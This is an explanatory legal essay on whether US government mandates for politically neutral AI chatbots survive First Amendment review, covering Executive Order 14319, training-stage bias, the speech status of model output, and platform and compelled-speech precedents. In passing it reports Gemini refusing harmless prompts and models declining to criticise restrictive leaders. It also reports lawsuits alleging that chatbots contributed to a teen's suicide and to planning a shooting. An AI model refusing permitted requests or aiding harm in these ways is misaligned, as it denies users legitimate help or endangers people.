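# Legal limits on government requirements that AI models be politically neutral

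## What neutrality mandates are and how to judge one

A neutrality mandate is any government demand that an AI model's answers favour no political party, viewpoint or ideology. Most such demands concern large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on large amounts of text to write answers to users' prompts. The best known is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about political bias in chatbots (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

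In the United States, whether a government demand for political neutrality is lawful depends mostly on the First Amendment, and the answer varies a good deal with the demand's form. The government can seek the same even-handed chatbot through a fine, a contract term or an official letter, but courts can apply a different legal test to each. Before applying any test, a judge will want to know how a model comes to give its political answers and which of those answers somebody chose.

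### How developers steer political answers

Developers shape a model's politics at several points, sometimes without meaning to. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that the developer selects, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers preferred by human raters or by other models applying written criteria. Once the product is live, the developer adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything, and often runs filters that catch forbidden requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes nearly all of these steps: a written "constitution" that calls for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, training that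 rewards answers with those traits, a system prompt with explicit instructions on neutrality, automated classifiers that look for election abuse, and a bias test before each launch.

Users also shape the answer. OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses building on its models and from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes objectivity as a default, which a user can override by asking explicitly. OpenAI revised the specification in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. So a one-sided speech for a candidate may be what the user asked for. It may also be something nobody intended, since OpenAI concedes that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the specification and never covers every situation.

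Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data closely matched the models' stances (a correlation of 0.88), and in most cases the base model already showed this match. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, ran a different test. They gave seven pairs of base and finished models short accounts of a clash between two countries and had each model pick the country that had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China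 at odds of about 18 to 1.

Qwen is the extreme case. Six of the seven model families shifted in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region, but with so few families, that could be chance. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, partly because one is about left and right and the other is about countries. Also, the most lopsided dataset that Ceron and colleagues found was a three-gigabyte post-training set, which a developer can curate far more closely than four terabytes of web text.

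Whether a slant is deliberate matters legally. A slant that a model absorbed from the web is hard to call anyone's message, while a sentence in a system prompt is plainly something a company wrote. A mandate aimed only at deliberate slant looks fairer, because developers cannot control everything their models produce, but it regulates the choices that are easiest to defend as the company's own speech.

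### The incidents behind the federal order

Trump's order cites three incidents as its reason and names no company. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. In the third case, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The technology site Gizmodo connected the examples to Google's Gemini. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reports the answer about misgendering and Musk's comment that it reflected the mistakes of the chatbot's creators.

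Google had explained the images long before the order. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The embarrassment came from both a deliberate choice and an accident. Google stopped the feature from generating images of people, at least temporarily, within three weeks of launch.

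These examples are thin evidence of a problem in government purchasing. They come from a consumer product, and Google had treated the image errors as a defect some seventeen months before Trump signed the order. Two of the three concern pictures, which Gemini made with a separate image model, while the order's buying rule covers models that write text. Gizmodo also noted that the order leaves out other problems, such as models that attribute bad qualities to users who write African American Vernacular English. A judge deciding whether officials want accuracy or a particular opinion may well consider which errors they chose to mention.

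### What the First Amendment restricts

The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", and it binds government, not companies. *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, starts from this principle. A developer can therefore give its chatbot a conservative or socialist slant without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, but a government that makes the developer remove the slant may violate the developer's rights. The amendment also protects against compelled speech, which is expression that the government forces a private person or company to make or carry.

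Courts sort speech rules by what triggers them. A limit on the volume of music in a public park is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the song is about. A rule is content-based if it depends on the subject or message of the speech. The worst kind of content-based rule is viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on "fighting words" that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion. The First Amendment does not normally protect fighting words, but the city had singled out certain ones for the ideas in them.

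A neutrality mandate is almost always content-based, because officials must examine an answer's political content to tell whether it complies. It is harder to say whether the mandate also discriminates by viewpoint. A legislator will argue that a duty to treat both parties alike takes no side. A developer can reply that "this party has the worse policy" is an opinion, and that the rule punishes it. The developer's case is easier to make when officials name the ideology they dislike, as Trump did with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI).

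The classification usually decides how hard a court will look at the rule. Lawyers call these tests levels of scrutiny.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based and viewpoint-based rules | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way of serving it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules; most limits on advertising and other commercial speech | An important or substantial interest, and a rule not substantially broader than necessary |
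| Review of factual disclosures | Duties to publish purely factual, uncontroversial information about one's own product or service | A reasonable link to preventing deception, and no undue burden |
| Rational-basis review | Some rules on conduct that affect speech only incidentally | A rational reason |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence of a real problem, and a concern that is important in the abstract may not be enough. For laws that mainly regulate conduct, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Court has at times struck down viewpoint-discriminatory laws without applying any level of scrutiny, as in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), which invalidated a bar on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks.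 The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* links this strict treatment of viewpoint discrimination to the risk that officials will suppress unpopular ideas, and notes an exception when the government itself is speaking.

### Four roles of government

The levels of scrutiny fit best when the government regulates, imposing rules that bind a company whether or not it seeks anything from the state. Governments also buy things, express their own views and make threats, and the law treats each differently.

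A government agency that needs a chatbot to summarise tax guidance can insist on one that leaves out party politics, and a company that objects can sell to someone else. R Street, a free-market think tank, concluded that Trump's order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it does not directly regulate how developers make or use LLMs. That is correct about direct regulation, but a purchase contract can also include terms that govern more than the product. A contract or grant term is an unconstitutional condition if it makes a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. R Street also worried about the precedent, because the order does not formally define "bias" and each administration could define it differently.

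When the government speaks for itself, it may take sides. The Supreme Court held in *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015) that Texas could refuse a licence plate with a Confederate flag, because the plates carried the state's own message. An agency that uses a chatbot on its website to explain its policies can fairly argue that the chatbot's answers are government speech too.

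Threats are also different because there may be no rule to test. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York official had pressured companies she supervised to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court held that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. Informal pressure by officials is usually called jawboning.

One document can combine the roles. In an FTC policy statement, an agency with enforcement powers tells companies how it interprets the law. The statement itself imposes no fines, so it falls somewhere between a regulation and a warning.

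### Four sample mandates

Four invented mandates make the tests easier to compare. They are illustrations, not real provisions.

- Sample A: a state law fines any public chatbot $10,000 for each answer that treats one party less favourably than another.
- Sample B: a law makes developers publish the results of political-bias tests.
- Sample C: a federal contract clause bars "ideological judgments" in a model that the government purchases.
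- Sample D: an attorney general sends a developer a letter demanding an explanation of its chatbot's answers about a president.

Sample A is the bluntest. A thousand offending answers would cost $10 million. The law has no exception for a user who asks for a campaign speech. Intent is also irrelevant, so the penalty is the same whether the model picked up a slant from web text or the developer wrote it into the system prompt.

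Sample B compels the company to speak about its product but does not regulate the model's answers. Some developers already do this voluntarily. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that two of its Claude models had scored 95% and 96% on its own test of even-handedness, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains how that company defines and measures bias. A legal duty would raise the question of whose definition of bias applies.

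Sample C borrows its key words from Trump's order but drops the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. Sample D is a letter that imposes no order or fine, but few companies would think it was sent only out of curiosity. It also concerns a subject that models may already be reluctant to discuss. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

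### The questions to ask, in order

1. Is the output speech? The law is unsettled. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects courts to protect LLM development or outputs, though without certainty, and advises policymakers to assume strong protection. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes: some of what developers do is expressive, but not everything is. If a chatbot's answers are not speech, Sample A becomes far easier to defend. Sample B does not escape so simply, because a published test report is the company's own statement whatever the status of the chatbot's answers.

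2. In what role does the government act? It regulates in Samples A and B, buys in Sample C and applies pressure in Sample D. Sample C could shift towards government speech if the agency uses the model to address the public in its own name.

3. What does the rule require? A duty to change answers is a heavier burden than a duty to disclose facts about them. A rule that depends on opinion is in more trouble than one that does not. This is also the point at which a court weighs the government's interest and looks for milder ways of serving it.

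4. Is the rule clear enough to apply? The civil-liberties group ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026) lists undue vagueness and overbreadth (reaching too much protected speech) alongside content and viewpoint discrimination as burdens on speech. A chatbot that writes a long defence of one party's position and a single sentence for the other's has treated them unequally on almost any reading of Sample A. Most pairs of answers will be closer than that, and a developer facing $10,000 a time may decide that its chatbot should not discuss parties at all.

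5. Who can sue, and when? A developer can wait for a fine and raise the First Amendment as a defence, or sue beforehand on the ground that the threat of enforcement already chills its speech. It can attack a law as applied to its own product or on its face, meaning as a whole, but the Supreme Court disfavours facial challenges and has made them hard to win. A company that loses business or faces an investigation because of what it said may have a claim for retaliation, that is, adverse government action taken because of protected speech. The recipient of Sample D's letter has the least to work with at the outset, since it has no penalty to contest and must first persuade a court that the letter amounts to a threat.

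## Whether a model's answers are protected speech

Sample A's fine raises a First Amendment problem only if the amendment covers a chatbot's answers. The chatbot has no rights of its own. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a federal appeals court remarked that a talking cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights, and in 2025 a Florida judge cited that remark in a case about a chatbot. A few scholars think an advanced enough AI could qualify one day, but the practical dispute is about people's rights. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical study, separates the rights of users and developers from any rights of the machine.

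### The developer as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets their procedures, much as an AI company picks training sources and adjusts the results with human feedback. Both want to give reliable answers, and corporations have speech rights. They admit that this argument may protect too much, since almost everything a company does affects what it says. They also take seriously the law professor Dan Burk's comparison of AI text to patterns in clouds, where a reader can find meaning that nobody put there. They reply that people build these models to produce meaningful text and train them to favour some kinds of content over others. They find the case for protection more convincing when a small group has carefully tuned a model to its own views.

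Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, starts from the premise that speech requires somebody to communicate something. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, shaped the game to convey a message. An LLM developer instead wants a system that can write almost anything. Most of its answers concern topics the developer has never considered, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Others contradict the developer's opinions, and nobody treats that as a malfunction. An LLM would also be a poor way to send a particular message, because training instils broad values and style, not specific statements.

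Salib compares training a model to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody would think the mother had spoken, and she may even dislike Aunt Jennifer. Salib argues that the same reasoning applies when a company trains a model, because a company's speech rights come from the people behind it. If none of them is speaking through the model, the company isn't either.

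I.e., the argument works well for rootworms and less well for politics.

A neutrality mandate targets the broad values and emphasis that Salib agrees training can instil. If a state fined parents for raising socialists, the parents would have a complaint of their own, regardless of whose speech the children's words were. Salib accepts that fine-tuning a model or rating its answers might itself be expressive, though he leans towards seeing rating as quality control, like rejecting a faulty brake part. But a developer's written rule on how to treat the two political parties, like the one in Anthropic's constitution, is hard to see as only quality control.

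### The user as reader and writer

Volokh and colleagues rely more on the audience's rights. The First Amendment protects "speech" without mentioning speakers, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, although the sender could be a foreign government. Americans likewise have a right to read Aristotle, even though he has no constitutional rights. Volokh and colleagues apply this reasoning to a state law restricting what AI models may write about abortion or gender identity. They say that such a law, even if neutrally worded, would keep readers from arguments they might find persuasive.

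Salib accepts that listeners have rights but considers them much weaker than speakers' rights. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court required only a legitimate and genuine reason for the refusal and let it stand. On Salib's reading, the government would often need little more to restrict AI outputs. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards *Mandel* as exceptional because it was an immigration case. A chatbot that an American company runs for American users is more like propaganda sent through the mail than a foreigner seeking entry.

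Users also write with these models. Several federal appeals courts have protected people who film the police, because a recording helps them speak later, and Volokh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI tools. Salib would count a model's output as the user's speech only once the user adopts it. For example, if Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and Betty gets the recipe wrong, the mistake is Betty's, but the poem becomes Amber's speech once she recites it as her own. Until a user adopts the output, Salib would treat the model as a tool for speech, which the government can regulate more freely than speech itself.

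Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that he deliberately ranks the companies' rights third, after users' rights to listen and to use tools for speech. This order has a practical advantage, because a company that relies on its users' rights does not have to claim that it meant every answer.

### Speech that belongs to nobody

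Other opponents of protection reach Salib's conclusion for different reasons. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a "speech certainty" test, under which speech counts only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Navaroli notes in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026) that their theory would also exclude spam filters and other products of the same kind of machine learning. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models do not intend to communicate and so do not produce speech.

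*If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) raises the main practical objection. If the First Amendment protects human text but not machine text, somebody must tell them apart, and the wording alone is seldom enough to do so. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Platforms might resort to identity checks, which would burden anonymous human speakers and still not prove who wrote the text. Branum concedes that the problem does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider, so the objection is little help against Sample A. Her alternative is more useful here. She would ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the government can justify the burden. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would also decide case by case, using evidence such as how far human prompts shape the results, and concludes that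 current chatbots' output is still linked to humans.

### What courts have said

The oldest relevant cases concern software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, for which the government required an export licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that a federal district court accepted that his code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 as to source code, the version that programmers read, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code was protected. The court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was directed at what the program did.

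Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers. That distinction matters for a rule against releasing a dangerous model, but it settles little about neutrality requirements. There, officials object to answers in plain English, such as a paragraph about tariffs, which people read rather than run as software.

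In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expressive. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour, without independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned in a concurrence that if people at a platform decide to exclude a viewpoint and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human has chosen to exclude a particular view if the platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts those are.

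A chatbot's political answers can fall on either side of her line. A system prompt that tells the model to favour one party resembles the algorithm with a human decision behind it. An opinion that emerged from training and surprised the developer resembles the AI tool running without human direction. The footnote is less of a threat to developers because the main commercial chatbots have content standards, which their developers write and publish, but it would matter more for a chatbot that told users whatever kept them talking.

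Lower courts have begun to address this gap. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block California's law on personalised feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the ruling, which its headline describes as protecting blocking speech but not recommending it. The decision concerns feeds of other people's posts, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

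*Garcia v. Character Technologies* dealt directly with a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's answers were speech that users had a right to receive.

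In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights. But she reasoned that the users' right was to receive speech, so the company had to show that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike, and had not said why words strung together by an LLM are speech. Citing Barrett's concurrence, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage".

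Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this plainly wrong, since stringing words together is speech. He says a court can reasonably ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is speech. He also blames the defence, at least as the judge described it, for relying on listeners' right to receive information. This let the companies avoid calling themselves publishers, a label that could have hurt them in a defamation case, but it gave up some of their best arguments. Relying on that right is also awkward when the listener was allegedly addicted to the chatbot.

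Conway's ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. She declined to decide, before hearing evidence, whether chatbot output is protected speech, and she never heard that evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

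The question has since come up again in a federal case over a killing at Florida State University. The victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In July 2026 Navaroli wrote that the case was still in its early stages and that US courts had given no definitive guidance. A month earlier, a German court had ruled against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries, calling the text the result of an algorithm and not the expression of anyone's conviction. The First Amendment does not apply in Germany, but American opponents of protecting models' answers make much the same argument.

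### Why neutrality mandates differ from safety rules

Nearly all the lawsuits so far concern physical harm, and most of the arguments against protection are about safety laws. Salib's example is a rule against releasing a model that produces the formula for a new chemical weapon. Officials must read the output to apply the rule, but they can justify the rule by the deaths it would prevent. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which upheld zoning limits on adult cinemas because the city said it was concerned about crime nearby, not the films.

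A neutrality mandate has no equivalent justification, because it prevents no harm like a poisoning or a crime that is separate from the objection to the opinion. Its defenders can argue that a few chatbots answer political questions for an enormous public, so a shared slant might move an election. That worry is serious, but the slant would move votes by persuading people, and the First Amendment generally does not let the government treat persuasion as an injury.

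Even *Garcia* gives little support to a neutrality mandate. Conway allowed the product-liability claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, not from ideas or expressions in it. Goldman thinks that line is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. But a complaint that a chatbot prefers one party's tax policy is about ideas, wherever one draws the line.

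Even if outputs are unprotected, Salib considers a ban on racist outputs constitutionally uncertain because it singles out a viewpoint. Courts might uphold such a rule under *Mandel*, but he suspects that the case was special, and he finds it especially harmful to distort what listeners can learn about a topic "in service of political orthodoxy". He advises lawmakers who regulate false outputs to police factual accuracy and leave opinion alone. By that standard, the "truth-seeking" half of the Unbiased AI Principles would be easier to defend as regulation than the "ideological neutrality" half.

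*R.A.V.*, the fighting-words case, supports the same conclusion because it limited the government's power to discriminate by viewpoint even within an unprotected category of speech. But the case concerned human speakers, and a court could decline to extend it to chatbot text if it did not consider that text speech at all.

### The government's dilemma

A state would have trouble defending Sample A by arguing that chatbot answers are nobody's speech. The $10,000 fine is for answers that favour a party, and an answer can do that only if it conveys a message. Its readers are then receiving political ideas, and the state is fining a company for delivering them.

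The lawyers can reply that text may influence a reader without being anyone's expression, just as a misprinted road sign can send a driver the wrong way. This argument is coherent and close to Salib's own position, but it raises the reader's right to receive ideas again. It also fits badly with complaints that developers slant their models on purpose. Trump's order targets ideological judgments that developers intentionally build into a model, and such judgments are plausibly the developers' own speech. This tension is less of a problem for the order than for Sample A, because a government choosing what to buy does not need to show that the product is not speech.

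The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in *Garcia* with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. If one state successfully argued that a "woke" chatbot's outputs were unprotected, another state could use the same argument against a conservative chatbot.

If developers claim an answer as their own speech, they may have to accept responsibility for a slant they would rather call a bug, as Google did with Gemini's images. They may also weaken their defence when somebody sues over a false answer. This is another reason to expect them to argue from their users' rights first.

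### The four samples if outputs are not speech

Sample A benefits the most. A court that fully followed Conway's reasoning would find no speech for users to receive and might review the fine like any other business regulation. On Salib's view, listeners would still have a claim, though a weaker one, and the rule's focus on political viewpoint would make this a strong case for it. A user who wants help with a campaign speech could also object that the law cripples a tool for speaking. The developer could still argue that the rule is too vague, because due process requires fair notice even where no speech is involved. Courts apply that requirement less strictly to ordinary business rules, however.

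If a model's answers are not speech, Sample B would still compel the developer's own speech. The state's position would be slightly stronger, though, because a bias test's result would look more like a fact about a product. Whether "bias" is such a fact is debatable.

This changes little for Sample C, because the agency could already choose a chatbot that suits its work. The developer could no longer argue that the clause makes it give up protected speech in the model's answers. It could still make a similar argument about its own published principles if officials applied the clause to them.

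If the chatbot's remarks about a president were not protected speech, the developer who receives Sample D's letter would have a harder time claiming unlawful pressure, because that claim requires protected speech for the official to suppress. The company would have to identify something its own people had said or written, perhaps the instructions behind those remarks, and show that the attorney general was targeting it.

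## Laws that require private AI companies to be neutral

If a court treats a chatbot's political answers as speech, Sample A conflicts with a recent Supreme Court decision on two very similar laws. Florida and Texas passed these laws in 2021 to stop large social media platforms from favouring some political views over others. Both states acted purely as regulators, so the platforms could not avoid the rules by turning down a state contract or grant.

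### The Florida and Texas platform laws

Florida's SB 7072 gave specific protections to political candidates and news organisations. Platforms could not ban candidates, and fines for doing so reached $250,000 a day for statewide races. Platforms also could not remove or demote a news organisation's posts based on content, or use their ranking algorithms on posts by or about candidates. They had to apply their own rules to users "in a consistent manner".

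Texas's HB 20 was simpler and went further. It barred platforms from "censoring" users because of their viewpoint, and it counted demoting a post or cutting off its advertising income as censorship. The state's solicitor general gave the example that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete posts supporting the group and keep those opposing it.

| | Florida SB 7072 | Texas HB 20 |
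|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over $100 million in yearly revenue, or over 100 million monthly users | Over 50 million monthly US users |
| Main rule | Protection for candidates and news organisations; consistent moderation | No moderation based on viewpoint |
| Duty to explain | A "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or altering a post | A reason at the time of removal, and an answer to any appeal within 14 days |
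| Appeals court, 2022 | Eleventh Circuit: most of it probably unconstitutional | Fifth Circuit: probably constitutional |

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued on behalf of members that include Facebook and YouTube. Trial judges blocked most of both laws in 2021, but the appeals courts then disagreed with each other. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reasoned that a platform uses editorial discretion when it removes a post under its own standards. Editorial discretion is a speaker's protected choice of what to include, leave out or put first in a compilation of speech. The court let a few disclosure requirements stand, including one that platforms publish their standards.

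The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that content moderation was not speech. It compared platforms to "indispensable conduits" for other people's information, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. The court added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

### What *Moody* held

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings because neither court had analysed the full reach of the law before it. In the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan also explained how the Fifth Circuit had misapplied the First Amendment.

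Facebook and YouTube apply their own written standards for what they will not promote in their main feeds. Kagan compared the result to a newspaper's opinion page. The overall selection is the platform's own, even though users write the individual posts. Under HB 20 a platform could no longer demote a post because it supported Nazi ideology or encouraged teenage suicide, so the law changed what the platform expressed. This was true even though the platforms exclude only a small share of posts and nobody would mistake a user's post for Facebook's own opinion.

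Texas openly meant the law to correct feeds that its officials thought were skewed against conservatives. Kagan wrote that deciding the proper mix of private speech is "no job for government". The Court did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because even intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and rebalancing speech is not such an interest. Texas had described its aim as preventing viewpoint discrimination. Kagan replied that this phrase refers to what governments may not do, and that a private company that prefers some views to others is exercising its own freedom.

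This is the most important part of the decision for AI, because a state might show that a chatbot differs from a feed in many technical ways and its law could still have the same forbidden purpose.

Lawyers can argue about how binding the passage is. Justice Clarence Thomas called the discussion unnecessary to the outcome, and Kagan herself limited it to the two main feeds and "the current record". Four justices, including Amy Coney Barrett, joined her opinion in full, giving it a bare majority. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted its account of the earlier cases but thought it too soon to apply them to Texas. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, points out that Barrett's separate opinion left several kinds of curation in doubt. Besides the AI tools discussed above, she mentioned companies that moderate content at the direction of foreign executives. That doubt could matter much more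 to Alibaba, whose Qwen model heavily favoured China, than to OpenAI. Still, a lower court that upheld a rebalancing law would have to explain why it was not following the Supreme Court's detailed instructions.

### Attacking a whole law at once

NetChoice and CCIA had challenged both laws on their face, which in a First Amendment case means showing that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh them against the rest. Everyone had argued about Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, but the laws might also have covered Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. If a state can lawfully regulate Venmo this way, that counts in the law's favour.

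The Supreme Court sent both cases back for this work, and progress has been slow. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit told the Texas trial court to find out how each platform's algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers operate. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* reports that the plaintiffs added a challenge to HB 20 as applied to their members in January 2025 and filed a brief on the law's scope that August. NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) names eight services, including Facebook and the neighbourhood site Nextdoor, and alleges that people wrote all of their moderation policies. That allegation matters because *Moody* left open how to treat feeds that only follow users' behaviour. The Texas case was still unresolved at the end of November 2025.

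Florida's case has got further, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in June, sends it to trial. Judge Robert Hinkle wrote that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that SB 7072 was viewpoint-based and aimed at supposed liberal bias. He found the law unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but the plaintiffs did not win summary judgment because they had not yet proved how those applications compared with the lawful ones. Hinkle held their "as-applied" claim to the same standard as their facial one because it covered a whole class of websites doing certain things. Florida continues to obey the part of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit approved.

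Florida had argued that algorithms choose what users see without any human involvement. Hinkle rejected this because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. The First Amendment therefore applies to "mixed curation", part human and part AI, as long as those people's judgments influence the feed. He thought Barrett's concern about technology belonged at a later stage, when a court asks whether the state has justified its rule. The state might be able to regulate a feed that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching more heavily than one that reflects a platform's own values.

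This reasoning applies well to chatbots, because their political answers also combine a developer's written standards with results nobody chose. But it comes from one trial judge in an unfinished case about feeds, and an appeals court could disagree.

States can still regulate the same companies for other reasons. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social media* (2026) describes an October decision in which the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The law affects speech, but the court considered it probably content-neutral, and a judge can apply an age limit without assessing a platform's political leaning.

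### The compelled-speech cases

*Moody* drew on fifty years of decisions about publishers and others who present speech, but the principle behind those decisions is older. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a rule under which schools had expelled children for refusing to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The Supreme Court held that officials cannot force people to profess a belief.

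*Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974) extended this protection to editors. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, wanted the *Miami Herald* to print his replies to its editorials against him, and a state law gave him that right. The Court struck down the law because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job, though it had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires controlled public opinion. It also worried that editors would avoid controversy if they had to print a reply to every attack on a candidate.

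Companies other than newspapers can also be protected from having to carry speech they disagree with. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), California ordered a private utility to include a consumer group's material in the envelopes with its bills and newsletter. The Court ruled for the utility, although no single opinion had a majority. The state could not make a company spread views it disagreed with in order to give the public a wider variety of views.

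*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) concerned a St Patrick's Day parade whose organisers admitted almost everyone. Massachusetts courts had ordered them to include a group that wanted to march under its own banner of gay pride. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the organisers, holding that a speaker does not need one clear message to have a right to leave something out. The ruling helps the developer of a chatbot that will discuss nearly anything but has firm rules on a few subjects.

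*303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023) involved speech made to order, which is closer to how chatbots work. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to sell wedding websites but not to create them for same-sex weddings. The Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her do so. A customer would have requested each site and supplied much of the information in it, yet the Court still treated the site as Smith's speech. But Colorado had agreed that her designs would be expressive, and no state is likely to concede that about an LLM.

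In all five cases, a person or company knew which message it objected to. A developer can say the same about an instruction to praise a party it dislikes, but less easily about a slant it discovered only when the state complained.

### Precedents for regulation

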